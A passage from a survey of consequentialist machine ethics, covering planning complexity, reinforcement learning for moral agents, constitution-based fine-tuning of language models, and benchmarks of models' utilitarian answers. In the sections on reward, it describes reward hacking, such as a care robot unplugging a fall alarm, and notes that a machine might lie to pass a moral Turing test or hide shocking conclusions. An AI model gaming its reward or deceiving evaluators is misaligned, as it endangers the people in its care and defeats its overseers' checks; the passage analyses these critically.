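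Some bad rules go unnoticed because each use does only a little harm. Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, suggests that artificial agents may need some uncertainty about the goals people give them, so that they pay attention to accumulating evidence of harm, bias or malfunction. They could then suspend a goal or ask for advice. Bauer's machine, for example, might review a rule after thirty residents in a row have reacted badly to it. It would then resemble Railton's sophisticated consequentialist, who doesn't calculate from day to day but would change a habit that turned out to do harm.

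Storing the calculator's answers as rules is also risky, because the machine may describe the situation too broadly when it saves the result. Suppose it correctly works out that it should not wake a woman for a missed vitamin tablet, and stores the rule "do not wake residents for missed tablets". That rule would also stop it from waking a resident who has missed a tablet that prevents strokes. If robots share their new rules, every copy would have this one, so someone should probably review a rule before it goes to the whole fleet.

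Another objection concerns conflicts between rules. The philosopher Brad Hooker argues that people should not settle them by calculating utility, partly because everyone would then lose confidence in the rules. Bauer replies, correctly, that machines have no confidence to lose, but the residents' confidence also matters. A woman who knows that her robot keeps secrets unless another rule conflicts will wonder how often such conflicts occur.

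*Moral Challenges for Bauer's Project of a Two-level Utilitarian AMA* (2022) compares Bauer's design with a rival by Don Howard and Ioan Muntean, which learns virtuous dispositions from examples. The paper finds serious problems in both and attributes them to the complicated relationship between human cognition and moral reasoning. The rule "do not humiliate anyone" illustrates the difficulty. It takes almost no memory to store, but a machine needs to understand people quite well to know when it applies.

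### How quickly the possibilities multiply

Even a machine that ought to calculate may be unable to. A robot with five possible actions at each of ten steps has 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, plans to choose from. Winfield's robot could simulate about 30 actions every half second, and at that rate it would need nearly two days to try them all. If each action can also turn out in two ways, each plan can unfold in 1,024 ways, which makes ten billion possibilities in total.

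Stenseke (2024), in *On the computational complexity of ethics*, studies this growth using computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory they require. Stenseke first assumes the machine has an oracle that gives the value of any act or plan in one step, to separate the difficulty of choosing from that of predicting. A machine that must pick one act from n then needs only n queries. If it may combine acts, four possible acts make 15 combinations, or 64 plans once their order matters. Ten acts make 1,023 combinations and 9,864,100 ordered plans. If the values follow no pattern, the machine has to check every plan, because any plan it skips might be the best.

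Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, n. With n = 60, n² is 3,600, while 2ⁿ is more than a billion billion. The main classes are these:

| Class | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P | A computer can answer the question in a tractable number of steps | Is any of these n acts worth at least 100, given a list of their values? |
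| NP | A computer can check a proposed solution in a tractable number of steps, though finding one may take far longer | Can some combination of acts satisfy all these conditions at once? |
| NP-hard | At least as hard as every problem in NP | What is the exact probability of an event in an arbitrary Bayesian network? |
| PSPACE | A computer can answer with a tractable amount of memory, however long it takes | Can a robot that sees only part of its surroundings reach a given expected total in a limited number of steps? |
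| EXPTIME and EXPSPACE | The time, or the memory, may grow exponentially | The hardest versions of planning with a Markov decision process fall in EXPSPACE |
| Undecidable | No program can answer every case correctly, even with unlimited time | The PSPACE example with no limit on the number of steps |

A problem is "complete" for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as everything else in it. The NP and PSPACE examples are both complete. Most computer scientists believe no tractable method exists for NP-hard problems, but nobody has proved it.

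The Bayesian network example applies to designs such as Utilibot, which would use these networks to predict falls and strokes. Stenseke stresses that the difficulty depends on the shape of the network. Suppose 20 yes-or-no events form a chain in which each depends only on the one before. A complete table of their combinations has over a million entries, but a program that works along the chain needs only about 80 multiplications to find the probability of the last event. When many events depend on many others, such shortcuts no longer work. A designer can keep the network simple, but the network may then leave out a connection that exists in the patient.

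The figure of 9,765,625 plans is also somewhat misleading, because many plans lead to the same situation. If a robot can be in only 1,000 situations and always knows which one it is in, it can work backwards from the last step and find the best action for each situation. With five actions and ten steps, that takes 50,000 evaluations if each action has only one possible result. But the number of situations doubles with each yes-or-no fact, so twenty such facts about a care home make about a million situations, and forty make about a trillion.

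### Whether rules are cheaper

Researchers disagree about how much computation an agent saves by following rules. Stenseke and Balkenius's *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms* reports two conflicting results. In 2005 Carson Reynolds found that both consequentialist and deontological evaluation can take exponential time in the worst case. In 2020 Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel found that a program can check a plan against a list of forbidden acts in linear time, so a plan twice as long takes about twice as long to check. They also found that checking whether a plan is permissible for a utilitarian is PSPACE-complete, which means no known algorithm can do it in polynomial time.

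The 2020 result makes sense because a program can check whether a plan includes a lie just by reading the plan, but to check whether the plan has the best outcome, it must also compare it with what every other plan could have achieved. Some moral rules are also hard to check, however. The same analysis found that principles of avoiding harm were co-NP-complete, which roughly means that a violation is easy to confirm once someone points it out, but showing that there is none can take a very long time.

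These figures also hold only if the machine already knows what counts as a lie or a harm. Stenseke points out that "do not harm others" is fairly easy to interpret for a car, where it mostly means avoiding collisions, but not for a classroom robot, because a child can be harmed in many ways. A machine could look up the right action in a table of all possible situations, but if each situation is described by 30 yes-or-no facts, the table would need over a billion entries, and someone would have to fill them in correctly.

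Stenseke and Balkenius measured the savings in a simulation. They created ten situations, each with a set of possible actions, and gave each action a random whole-number value from −40 to +40. The programs did not know these values at first and learned each one by trying the action. Each program made 300 decisions, and the measure of cost was the number of steps it took. They compared three programs:

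- **ConsExplore** tries every action in a situation, then searches all the recorded values for the highest one each time the situation comes up.
- **ConsExploit** takes the first action it finds with a positive value, so it settles for good enough.
- **ConsExploreDeo** works like ConsExplore until it has found the best action, then saves it as a rule for that situation.

All three approached their long-run results after about 100 decisions. ConsExploit was much faster than ConsExplore but got worse results. ConsExploreDeo did as well as ConsExplore in a twentieth of the steps.

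The best option can be much better than one that is merely good enough. When values are random, the first positive one averages 20.5, whereas the best of ten averages about 33. An agent that saves the best option can reuse it with little further computation, which supports Bauer's idea of turning calculations into rules.

However, the twentyfold saving comes from a very favourable setting. The same ten situations recurred with the same values, so a saved answer never went out of date. If every situation had been new, ConsExploreDeo would have had no rules to use and saved nothing. The saving also has little to do with deontology. The program's rules are stored results, a standard programming technique to avoid repeating a calculation, and they have no authority apart from the calculations behind them. The learning method would be unacceptable in a hospital because about half of the actions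 did harm when the program tried them. Stenseke and Balkenius recommend exploring every action only where none is devastating. They also note that in a real machine, the ethical calculation may require a trivial amount of computation compared with sensing and training.

### Faster hardware and good approximations

Faster computers help less than one might expect when the possibilities multiply at every step. With five actions per step, a computer must be five times as fast to plan one step further ahead in the same time, and one that is a million times as fast gains only eight steps. Stenseke gives the example of someone choosing ingredients at a salad bar, where any combination might taste unexpectedly good or awful. At a billion combinations per second, 50 ingredients take 13 days. Sixty take about 37 years. (The paper's figure of 37 billion years would be right for one combination per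 second.)

Approximation is more promising, because a robot rarely needs the best plan. Stenseke objects that a designer must then say how far from the best is acceptable, and that the answer may vary from case to case. This is a fair demand, but it is a weak objection to approximation because the robot's probabilities and values are estimates anyway. If its figure for the risk of a stroke could be wrong by a factor of ten, there is little point in taking a week to find the exact best plan based on that figure.

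Some approximations have a guaranteed limit on their error. Suppose each step can add or subtract at most 1, and the machine multiplies the value of each later step by a further 0.9. Everything after the hundredth step changes the total by less than 0.0003, so the machine can stop looking ahead there, even though the problem with no time limit is undecidable. But a consequentialist who thinks that harm next year matters as much as harm today can't accept those shrinking weights merely because they make the problem easier. A hundred steps are also still far too many for the machine to search through every plan.

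Other problems are hard even to approximate. In one of Stenseke's examples, a kindergarten has more children than babysitters, and any unwatched child may get into mischief. Deciding whom to watch is a version of the restless bandit problem. For restless bandits in general, it is PSPACE-hard even to tell whether the best possible score is above zero, so no tractable method can guarantee a fixed share of that score. Approximate prediction in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. It becomes tractable if the network contains no probabilities close to zero, but a care robot needs the network partly to predict rare disasters.

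These worst-case results show that no tractable method works for every kindergarten, however strange. But kindergartens tend to be fairly similar, and babysitters do well enough by watching the toddlers near the stairs. *How to build nice robots* (Stenseke, 2025) recommends developing moral machines from the bottom up, with close attention to the human practices they will join. This also makes computational sense, because shortcuts rely on regularities in a practice.

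Stenseke concludes in the 2024 paper that perfect moral machines are impossible, and suggests that consequentialism may work better as a theoretical ideal than as a decision-making strategy. Bales could have accepted both points. Neither rules out a machine that starts from a good rule and uses whatever time it has to look for something better. If a resident collapses, such a robot can call for help at once and, while the phone rings, work out whether to start chest compressions.

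## Training a machine to weigh consequences instead of programming it

A programmer wrote the danger scores for Winfield's robot and decided how far ahead it would look. A machine can instead learn from experience which actions turn out well. The usual method is reinforcement learning. The 2024 systematic review *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* describes a notable trend towards it among researchers who want machines to behave ethically.

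### Reward as a scale of value

In reinforcement learning, the agent is always in some state, such as "the resident is awake and can stand". It takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and moves to a new state with a certain probability. A policy is a rule that picks an action for each state. The agent looks for the policy that maximises

E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ]

R(sₜ, aₜ) is the reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ at step t. The discount factor γ shrinks later rewards, and E is the expected value if the agent follows the policy. This applies the expected-value rule to a whole way of acting instead of a single act.

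Suppose a care robot helps a resident out of bed each morning. If it lifts her, the reward is 5, but there is a 0.2 chance each time that she becomes permanently too weak to stand. If it steadies her while she gets up by herself, the reward is 4 and she stays strong. Once she is too weak to stand, the reward is 1 every morning. With a discount factor of 0.9, always steadying her is worth 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40, and always lifting her is worth about 24. With a discount factor below 0.625, lifting is worth more, because the later mornings when she can no longer stand count for too little. An engineer might choose the discount factor just to make training run smoothly, but in this example it determines whether the robot learns to steady her or to lift her and risk her ability to stand.

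The robot starts without these figures. It keeps an estimate of how good each action is in each state. After each action, it shifts the estimate for that action slightly towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the state it reached. It can learn that lifting weakens residents only by lifting them until some of them can't stand. Engineers can avoid this by training the robot in a simulator, but then the simulator has to model how unused muscles weaken.

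After training, the robot doesn't need to calculate anything. It takes the action its policy gives for the current state, much like a machine that looks up answers in a table.

A reward can also depend on the kind of act, regardless of its consequences. A designer might subtract 10 for every lie, just as Ecoffet and Lehman gave their agents deontological scores before combining the theories by vote. But an agent that maximises its total reward will tell one lie today to avoid telling two next week, unless it heavily discounts next week's rewards. The agent is therefore consequentialist in form, even when the designer rewards it for doing its duty.

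### Learning a reward that nobody has written down

Nobody has a reliable list of rewards for moral behaviour. Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making*, propose that an agent should learn the right reward while it acts. They use a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent has to infer the hidden part of the state from what it observes. The hidden part is often something physical, such as whether anyone is behind a door, but here it is the correct ethical utility function. The agent starts with a probability for each candidate function and updates these probabilities when people answer its questions, show it what to do or react to its behaviour.

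The first demonstration is Cake or Death, a deliberately absurd problem from Stuart Armstrong. An agent assigns equal probability to baking cakes being right and to killing people being right. It can bake one cake, kill three people, or ask a companion who knows which is right.

| Policy | If baking is right (0.5) | If killing is right (0.5) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bake | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
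| Kill | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Ask, then do what is right | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The agent asks, as long as asking lowers its score by less than 0.5. If it could not ask, it would kill, even if it were 70% sure that killing was wrong, since killing would then score 0.9 and baking 0.7. This happens because the example deducts nothing for killing people when killing is wrong. If it deducted 3, killing would score 0 at even odds and the agent would bake. Uncertainty about the reward therefore protects people only if the candidate reward functions penalize the harms that matter.

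Armstrong used the problem to expose a flaw in another design, in which the agent maximises a blend of the candidate functions weighted by its current probabilities. On the current blend, baking is worth 0.5 and killing 1.5. The agent predicts that if it asks, it will end up baking half the time and killing half the time, for an average of 1, so it prefers to kill without asking. Abel and colleagues avoid this because their agent's target is always the same correct function, and the answer only improves its estimate of that function.

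In their second demonstration, the Burning Room, a person sends a robot to fetch an object from a room that may be on fire. The robot does not know whether its owner cares more about the object or about the robot. If there is a fire, the short route goes through it, and the robot is destroyed with probability 0.7. The long route is safe for the robot, but there is a 0.05 probability that the object burns in the meantime. Fetching the object adds 10 by the short route and 6 by the long one. Losing the robot subtracts 5 if the owner cares more about the object and 20 otherwise. Asking the owner subtracts 0.5. Abel and colleagues give the values below for the case where there is a fire. The last row follows from them if asking causes negligible delay.

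| Policy | Owner prefers the object | Owner prefers the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Short route | 6.5 | −11 |
| Long route | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Ask, then choose | 6.0 | 5.2 |

Abel and colleagues conclude that the robot should ask first. If the probability that the owner prefers the object is 0.5, their figures do not quite support this, because asking is worth 5.6 on average and the long route is worth 5.7. Asking is best only if that probability is between about 0.63 and 0.97.

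The figures are also inconsistent. The 5.7 leaves out a penalty of 10 for letting the object burn, which would lower it to 5.2 and put asking narrowly ahead. The −11 includes no credit for the object if the fire destroys the robot, but the 6.5 includes full credit. Without that credit, the 6.5 becomes −0.5, and the robot should take the long route whatever its owner prefers. These errors show how easily someone can get a reward wrong, even in a problem with three actions. They do not undermine the general idea that an agent should ask when the answer might change its choice and a mistake would be serious.

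Abel and colleagues add that such an agent would not perform horrible medical experiments to find out whether they are wrong, because it avoids ways of learning that might carry a large penalty. This holds if the agent already suspects that the experiments are terrible. But an agent whose candidate functions all assigned the experiments no penalty, as Cake or Death does for a wrongful killing, would have no such reason to avoid them.

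The companion in these examples is always right, but real people disagree and make mistakes. Abel and colleagues list the choice of teacher as an open problem. One person could teach the agent and take responsibility for what it does, or the agent could learn many people's preferences and maximise some combination of them. The second option requires comparing one person's preferences with another's, which is the same problem as with Ann's and Bo's ratings.

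### Whether a reward-maximiser is a utilitarian

In *Expected Utilitarianism*, Heather Roff argues that a reinforcement learner is a hedonistic act utilitarian. Reward corresponds to pleasure, and the right action is the one expected to produce the most reward in the long run. Roff thinks researchers who adopt the mathematics of reinforcement learning may therefore commit themselves to a moral theory without noticing.

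A reinforcement learner and a utilitarian both maximise something, but a utilitarian counts everyone's pleasure equally. A chess program trained to win gets no reward for its opponent's enjoyment, so it is closer to an egoist. It would become utilitarian only if its designer wrote a reward that added up everybody's welfare. Roff accepts that a reinforcement learner has no moral feelings and is not social to begin with, so it is less able than a human utilitarian to notice the harm it does to others.

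Roff also argues that reinforcement learning merges the criterion of rightness with the decision procedure. In a reinforcement learner, the same reward defines what a good choice is and guides the agent's choices. Roff thinks the two tend to merge even for people. Someone who sees that breaking a rule would do more good must either break it, and so act like an act utilitarian, or follow it out of mere "rule worship".

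This is a fair description of the agent's position. A person following Hare's rules can question whether a rule still serves its purpose, but an ordinary reinforcement learner has no way to check whether its reward does. The designer, however, can still distinguish the reward from its purpose. Suppose the designer wants residents to be safe from falls and rewards a robot whenever the fall alarm stays silent. If the robot unplugs the alarm, it maximises its reward but fails by the designer's criterion.

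Engineers call this reward hacking. Roff considers it an old problem for utilitarians and compares it to Robert Nozick's "experience machine", which would give you the best possible feelings for the rest of your life, none of them caused by real events. A consistent hedonist should plug in, and an agent that maximises its reward signal should likewise take control of the signal if it can.

Abel and colleagues respond to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version of this objection. They say it applies only to agents that maximise the rewards they observe. An agent with access to its reward function can use it to evaluate a plan to unplug the alarm, and will find that a silent alarm prevents no falls. This is a good answer if the function refers to falls themselves and the agent can detect them without the alarm. If the designer wrote the reward in terms of the alarm, access to the function doesn't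 help.

Roff suggests adding constraints, or giving the agent a signal that it has had enough reward. The signal might stop a robot from going to extremes for a little more reward, but it would not stop the robot from unplugging the alarm if that were the easiest way to get enough.

### When a trained agent's behaviour counts as moral

In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) ask when a trained agent's behaviour can correctly be called moral. Metanormative theory studies concepts such as "right", "good" and "reason" across domains such as morality, law and self-interest. An action can be right in terms of self-interest but morally wrong. A reward function gives an agent a standard, but that standard might belong to any of these domains. Knoks and Slavkovik conclude that the agent needs a separate moral reward function, and that its behaviour is moral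 if it follows a policy that maximises this reward.

They use this test to compare designs. In one, Noothigattu and colleagues trained a program to play Pac-Man without eating ghosts, although the game awards 200 points for each. The program learned one policy from the game's points and another from demonstrations of the desired behaviour, and a third component switched between them. The rewards it learned from the demonstrations combined the usual incentives to eat dots with a penalty for eating ghosts. Knoks and Slavkovik object that the system contains no purely moral standard, so there is no principled basis for calling the result moral.

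Abel and colleagues' agent does have a moral standard, in its hidden ethical utility function. But Knoks and Slavkovik think the moral theory in Cake or Death is very odd because it implies that killing three people is right in one of the states. They compare the case to that of an agent that is unsure whether it is rational to eat well or to commit suicide, asks, and then does whichever it is told. They also call the moral behaviour of Abel and colleagues' agent incidental, because the agent maximises expected reward instead of the moral reward itself.

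The second criticism seems too strong. An agent that does not know the correct moral function is in the same position as Jill, who acted well when she prescribed the second-best drug. The first criticism is more serious, but it also applies to the test that Knoks and Slavkovik propose. A designer could write a moral reward function that favours killing, and an agent that maximised it would pass. Passing the test can show that moral words apply to an agent's behaviour, but not that the behaviour is good.

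Knoks and Slavkovik's most useful point for engineers is that giving each action a single reward makes choices hard to explain. Smoking is pleasant but unhealthy, while running is uncomfortable but healthy. A single reward combines these considerations into one number, so the only explanation for a choice is that it maximised the reward. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues instead use a separate reward for each value and rank the rewards in a fixed order. Knoks and Slavkovik prefer this design but object to the fixed order, because which value matters more can depend on the situation. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a promise to meet a friend for dinner, but a promise might matter more than a small benefit to a child.

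### One language model, four constitutions

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models. People or other models judge the answers, and training makes the preferred kinds of answer more likely. This reward measures approval of what a model writes, so the later effects on the user count only if the judges considered them.

Developers can also fine-tune a model on examples of good answers. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Guillermo Del Pinal and colleagues tested whether such examples could give a model a particular moral outlook. They trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, to be helpful but gave it no safety training. They then wrote four constitutions of ten articles each. One was consequentialist and one was deontological. The third described a virtuous agent based on Aristotle's ethics. The fourth described a subordinate agent that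 takes its goals from humans, based on his account of the "natural slave".

For each constitution, a much larger model repeatedly criticised and revised the helpful-only model's answers to 500 harmful requests. The researchers then fine-tuned a copy of the small model on these revised answers and 500 ordinary helpful ones. One request asked how to ruin a co-worker's reputation, and the helpful-only model listed more than 35 ways. All four revised answers were refusals. The reason given in the consequentialist answer was that ruining the co-worker's reputation would erode trust and make the team less effective, and in the deontological answer it was that nobody may use an innocent person merely as a means.

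The team also trained narrower models, for which the 500 harmful requests were either all about harassment or all about illegal acts. The table shows how often each model gave a harmful answer to 240 requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test. The helpful-only model did so 92.1% of the time.

| Constitution | Trained on mixed requests | Trained on harassment only | Trained on illegal acts only |
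|---|---|---|---|
| Virtuous | 4.4% | 22.0% | 9.5% |
| Deontological | 6.3% | 22.8% | 10.2% |
| Consequentialist | 7.8% | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| Subordinate | 15.8% | 35.8% | 19.4% |

With mixed training, the virtuous model was the safest, the deontological and consequentialist models did not differ significantly, and the subordinate model was the least safe. With harassment training alone, the consequentialist model was the safest. Even the least safe narrow model was far safer than the helpful-only model.

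The narrow models also became safer on kinds of request that the team had removed from their training. After training on illegal acts, the consequentialist model still gave harmful answers to 24.4% of requests for misinformation, compared with 15.2% for the deontological model and 13.3% for the virtuous one. After training on harassment, the consequentialist model gave harmful answers to 31.9% of requests about chemical and biological weapons, compared with 36.7% for the deontological model and 44.3% for the virtuous one.

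Del Pinal and colleagues conclude that developers should measure how well a moral outlook carries over to new kinds of request, as well as how safe it makes a model on familiar ones. That seems right, because the rankings changed. But the results do not establish which theory carries over best, since the answer depended on the narrow category. The team also trained only one model for each combination, so their error bars do not include variation between training runs.

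Helping someone build a bomb is wrong under all four constitutions, so a safety test of this kind cannot show whether a model weighs consequences. The team therefore asked each model whether it would make each of 360 statements, such as "I should try to maximize the happiness of as many people as possible". Another language model judged whether the replies agreed with utilitarianism, deontology, virtue ethics or deference to authority.

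| Model | Agreement with utilitarianism | Agreement with deontology |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only | 61% | 63% |
| Consequentialist, mixed requests | 82% | 13% |
| Consequentialist, harassment only | 84% | 32% |
| Consequentialist, illegal acts only | 75% | 56% |
| Deontological, mixed requests | 16% | 63% |
| Deontological, harassment only | 35% | 96% |
| Deontological, illegal acts only | 60% | 94% |

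Although the training contained no statements like these, learning to refuse harmful requests in consequentialist terms made the model endorse consequentialist beliefs more generally. With mixed training, agreement with utilitarianism rose by 21 percentage points and agreement with deontology fell by 50.

Agreement with moral statements is weak evidence of how a model makes decisions. The helpful-only model and the deontological model trained on illegal acts both agreed with most of the utilitarian statements and most of the deontological ones, although the two theories conflict. The judge's decisions also depended on the reasons a model gave. The consequentialist and deontological models both answered yes when asked about perfecting their character. The consequentialist model's reason was that good character leads to good outcomes, and the judge counted its answer as disagreement with virtue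 ethics. The deontological model's reasons included that virtue fits with moral duty, and the judge counted its answer as agreement.

None of the statements required a model to estimate a probability or choose between two harms. A model that agrees it should maximise happiness might still fail to wake a resident who has missed a stroke tablet, because it underestimates the risk or never compares waking them with letting them sleep. The consequentialist constitution might not correct this, because one of its articles treats consequentialism mainly as a criterion of rightness and lets the agent decide by rules of thumb. A model could therefore follow the constitution perfectly and seldom calculate anything.

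### Constitutions that mix rules and weighing

Anthropic's published constitution for Claude sets a few absolute prohibitions but generally favours weighing considerations with judgement. The prohibitions work like the filter that a designer can put in front of an expected-value calculation.

Del Pinal and colleagues worry that a developer might train a model on the virtuous constitution's answers about cybercrime and the deontological constitution's answers about misinformation, because each did best in its own category. The result could be "a kind of ethical Frankenstein", whose behaviour in a new situation depends on several competing, half-formed outlooks. This worry seems reasonable when the combined examples rest on conflicting principles. It applies less clearly to a single document that sets out which considerations come first, but the experiment did not include one. The two rival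 constitutions were also less pure than their names suggest, since the deontological one allowed exceptions in catastrophes.

### How utilitarian language models' answers are

Researchers have also given existing models dilemmas and recorded their answers. In 2025, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported that o1-mini, an OpenAI model trained to reason before answering, was more utilitarian than GPT-4o, which had not been trained that way. They asked whether better reasoning might make models more utilitarian in general. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026), Himmelreich repeated the test with four OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025 and varied the wording. The original wording only named the dilemma and asked a question such as "Should I pull the lever?" Another version described the situation in full. The table shows how often each model endorsed sacrificing one person to save five.

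| Model | Trolley, named only | Trolley, described | Footbridge, named only | Footbridge, described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 100% | 7% | 0% |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 100% | 100% | 2% | 71% |
| o3 (reasoning) | 86% | 94% | 5% | 43% |

GPT-4o's low score on the first wording came from refusals and unclear answers, which made up 69% of its responses, rather than from a rights-based objection. When asked whether pulling the lever is morally permissible, it answered yes 99% of the time. On the trolley case, then, reasoning made the answers steadier but no more utilitarian. On the footbridge case, the reasoning models were more likely to favor pushing the man when given a full description, so Pfeffer and colleagues were partly right.

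Even these figures may not be stable. Himmelreich tested GPT-4o on the original trolley question twice, nine days apart, and its rate of utilitarian answers fell from 30% to 14%, although the model's version number had not changed. GPT-4o mini answered yes to every version of the trolley question, including one that reversed the meaning of "yes" and "no", so its perfect score may reflect only a tendency to answer yes.

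Newer models lean towards different ethical frameworks. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave 100 scenarios to five models available in April 2026 and asked each for a verdict and the ethical framework behind it. The models labelled at least three quarters of their answers utilitarian or deontological. Gemini 3 Flash labelled about 59% of its answers utilitarian, while GPT-5.5 leaned furthest towards deontology, which it named for 41% to 45% of its answers. Even so, all five models gave the same verdict in 79 of the 100 scenarios when they answered without extended reasoning.

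Turning on extended reasoning changed the models' labels more often than their verdicts. DeepSeek-V3.1 changed its verdict in 8% of scenarios and its label in 19%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its verdict in 1% and its label in 9%. This is a reason not to treat a model's description of its own ethics as an account of how it decides. It does not prove that the labels are rationalisations, because different theories often support the same verdict.

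Most of these tests force a choice between two options. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) instead tests whether models can propose other options, and scores the answers against criteria from several theories. GPT-5 averaged 85 out of 100 on the utilitarian criteria and about 93 on the deontological ones, compared with 74 and 77 for people. A single answer can therefore do well on both sets of criteria. Shouting a warning to the people on the track, for example, can save lives while respecting rights.

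Models also rate moral dilemmas differently after discussing them with each other. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) had six models rate, from 1 to 7, how acceptable it would be to harm someone for the greater good. Each model rated the dilemmas alone, then discussed them with one or two copies of itself over six rounds. In personal dilemmas, such as pushing someone to save five others, group discussion raised the odds of a higher rating by about 80%. All six models shifted this way, although GPT-4.1 did so clearly only in groups of three. Discussion did not significantly change ratings in impersonal dilemmas, such as flipping a switch.

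Human groups also become more willing to endorse harming one person to help others, and one recent study found that this is because they become more sensitive to consequences. Keshmirian and colleagues think the causes in language models are different and vary from model to model. Some groups of models may have become more willing to break moral rules, which is not the same as weighing consequences better. In either case, if a hospital tests a single copy of a model and then has three copies discuss each patient, its test results may understate how readily they will recommend harming one person to help others.

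## Testing whether the machine decides well

A hospital that wants to test a moral machine has to decide what counts as a correct answer. Suppose HedonMed overrides the man who refuses a life-saving antibiotic on religious grounds. Most doctors would call this a failure, but a utilitarian could reply that HedonMed calculated correctly and the doctors' intuitions are wrong. If the hospital grades by utilitarian standards instead, HedonMed passes, but this shows only that its arithmetic is right. Jeremy would also get full marks on such a test, even though it would let a woman sleep through the risk of a stroke.

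Tolmeijer and colleagues point out that a thermostat is much easier to test than a moral machine, because it either turns on the heating at the right temperature or does not. They add that the problem matters less in practice than in theory, since people largely agree about ordinary situations and designers can keep machines away from contested ones. That is fair for a robot that fetches nurses, but the missed medicine was also an ordinary situation, and the problem there was in the numbers rather than in moral disagreement.

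Few builders have tested their systems thoroughly. Tolmeijer and colleagues report that over half of the authors in their 2020 survey gave no evaluation or only an informal one, such as a few example scenarios or a remark that the results looked reasonable. (In their table it is exactly half, with 11 entries unevaluated and 14 evaluated informally.) Of the other 25 entries, 15 have tests, nine have proofs and one has both. The proportion is similar for the purely consequentialist systems. Five of the nine have no evaluation or an informal one, and Jeremy and Utilibot have none. Tolmeijer and colleagues also found no benchmarks for checking whether a system works as it should.

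### Agreement with people

Testers can base the correct answers on public opinion, expert judgment or the law, but Tolmeijer and colleagues see problems with each. Broad majorities once accepted slavery, and experts in ethics disagree about fundamental questions. The law permits most lies, but people would not want a care robot that lied constantly.

The Andersons rely on experts for testing as well as for training. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) describes their "ethical Turing test", which compares a machine's choice in a dilemma with the one an ethicist would make. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), the Andersons argue that it is unfair to reject the whole field because of a few extreme dilemmas, since many real dilemmas do not involve life or death.

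A high rate of agreement with ethicists can still be hard to interpret. Suppose a test has 100 cases from a care home. In 90 easy cases every plausible theory gives the same answer, and in the other ten the ethicists disagree with utilitarianism. A utilitarian machine that makes no mistakes scores 90, while a machine that gives the ethicists' answers in the other ten but gets nine easy cases wrong scores 91. Testers should therefore report the easy cases separately, because a mistake there is a mistake under every plausible theory, while the disputed cases mainly show which theory the machine follows.

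### The moral Turing test

In *Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent*, Allen, Varner and Zinser proposed a test that does not require agreement on the right answers. It adapts Alan Turing's test of machine intelligence, in which a judge exchanges written messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. In the moral version, they discuss only morality, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell it from the person.

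One flaw of the moral Turing test is that a machine could fail by giving better answers than a person. A care robot would also give itself away if it honestly explained that waking the resident scored −1.3 and waiting scored −4, even though it had chosen well. Allen, Varner and Zinser therefore suggested a comparative version, in which judges say whose responses are more moral. Language models can already do well at this. In one experiment, 299 American adults rated moral evaluations without knowing their source, and they rated GPT-4's higher than people's on almost every measure, including virtue and trustworthiness.

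Doing better than a person on average is still a weak standard for a machine that makes serious decisions. A machine could give slightly better advice 99 times, recommend killing a patient on the hundredth, and still pass. Both versions also test what a machine says, so one that can lie may pass by describing whatever choice the judges would like. HedonMed would have an advantage because its designers want it to withhold any decision that would shock its users, so the judges would never hear the conclusions they most needed to examine.

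Arnold and Scheutz (2016), in *Against the moral Turing test*, conclude that the moral Turing test is not enough. They would rather have builders make a system's decision-making explicit and then verify it. Bohn defended the test in *The Moral Turing Test*, Diane Proudfoot replied in 2024, and Bohn answered in *In Defense of the Moral Turing Test* (2025). A conversation may be a good way to find out whether people accept a machine's explanations, but it is poor evidence of what a robot will do in practice.

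### Dilemmas as benchmarks

The most popular way to evaluate a moral machine is to give it simulated dilemmas, especially the trolley problem. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, explains that dilemmas appeal to engineers because any machine can face the same ones, whether it follows rules or has learned from data, and whichever theory it implements. Researchers can also add more dilemmas if the existing ones cover too few kinds of situation. Nallur grants that some critics think dilemmas are unsuitable altogether, but expects engineers to keep using them until somebody proposes another objective test.

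In *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, LaCroix (2022) argues that using a moral dilemma as a benchmark is a category mistake. A benchmark consists of data and a way of scoring performance on it, so it needs correct answers, but philosophers design dilemmas to have no clear answer. When Philippa Foot introduced the trolley problem in 1967, she was writing about abortion and wanted to explain why people accept one act and reject another with the same result. Such a case can establish, at most, that if someone has certain intuitions, a particular explanation accounts for them.

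Researchers can fill in the missing answers from a survey such as the Moral Machine, but the score then measures how closely a machine agrees with the respondents. The surveys on social status showed that respondents' answers can depend heavily on the options they are given.

LaCroix allows one exception. If some form of utilitarian calculation were the correct moral theory, as builders of consequentialist machines may well believe, dilemmas would have right answers and so could serve as a test. Even then, a trolley problem would test very little of the procedure, because it specifies the options and their outcomes. It would not have exposed the fault in the self-driving car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 as she walked her bicycle in the street. The car's software had apparently alternated between classifying her as a vehicle, a person and another object.

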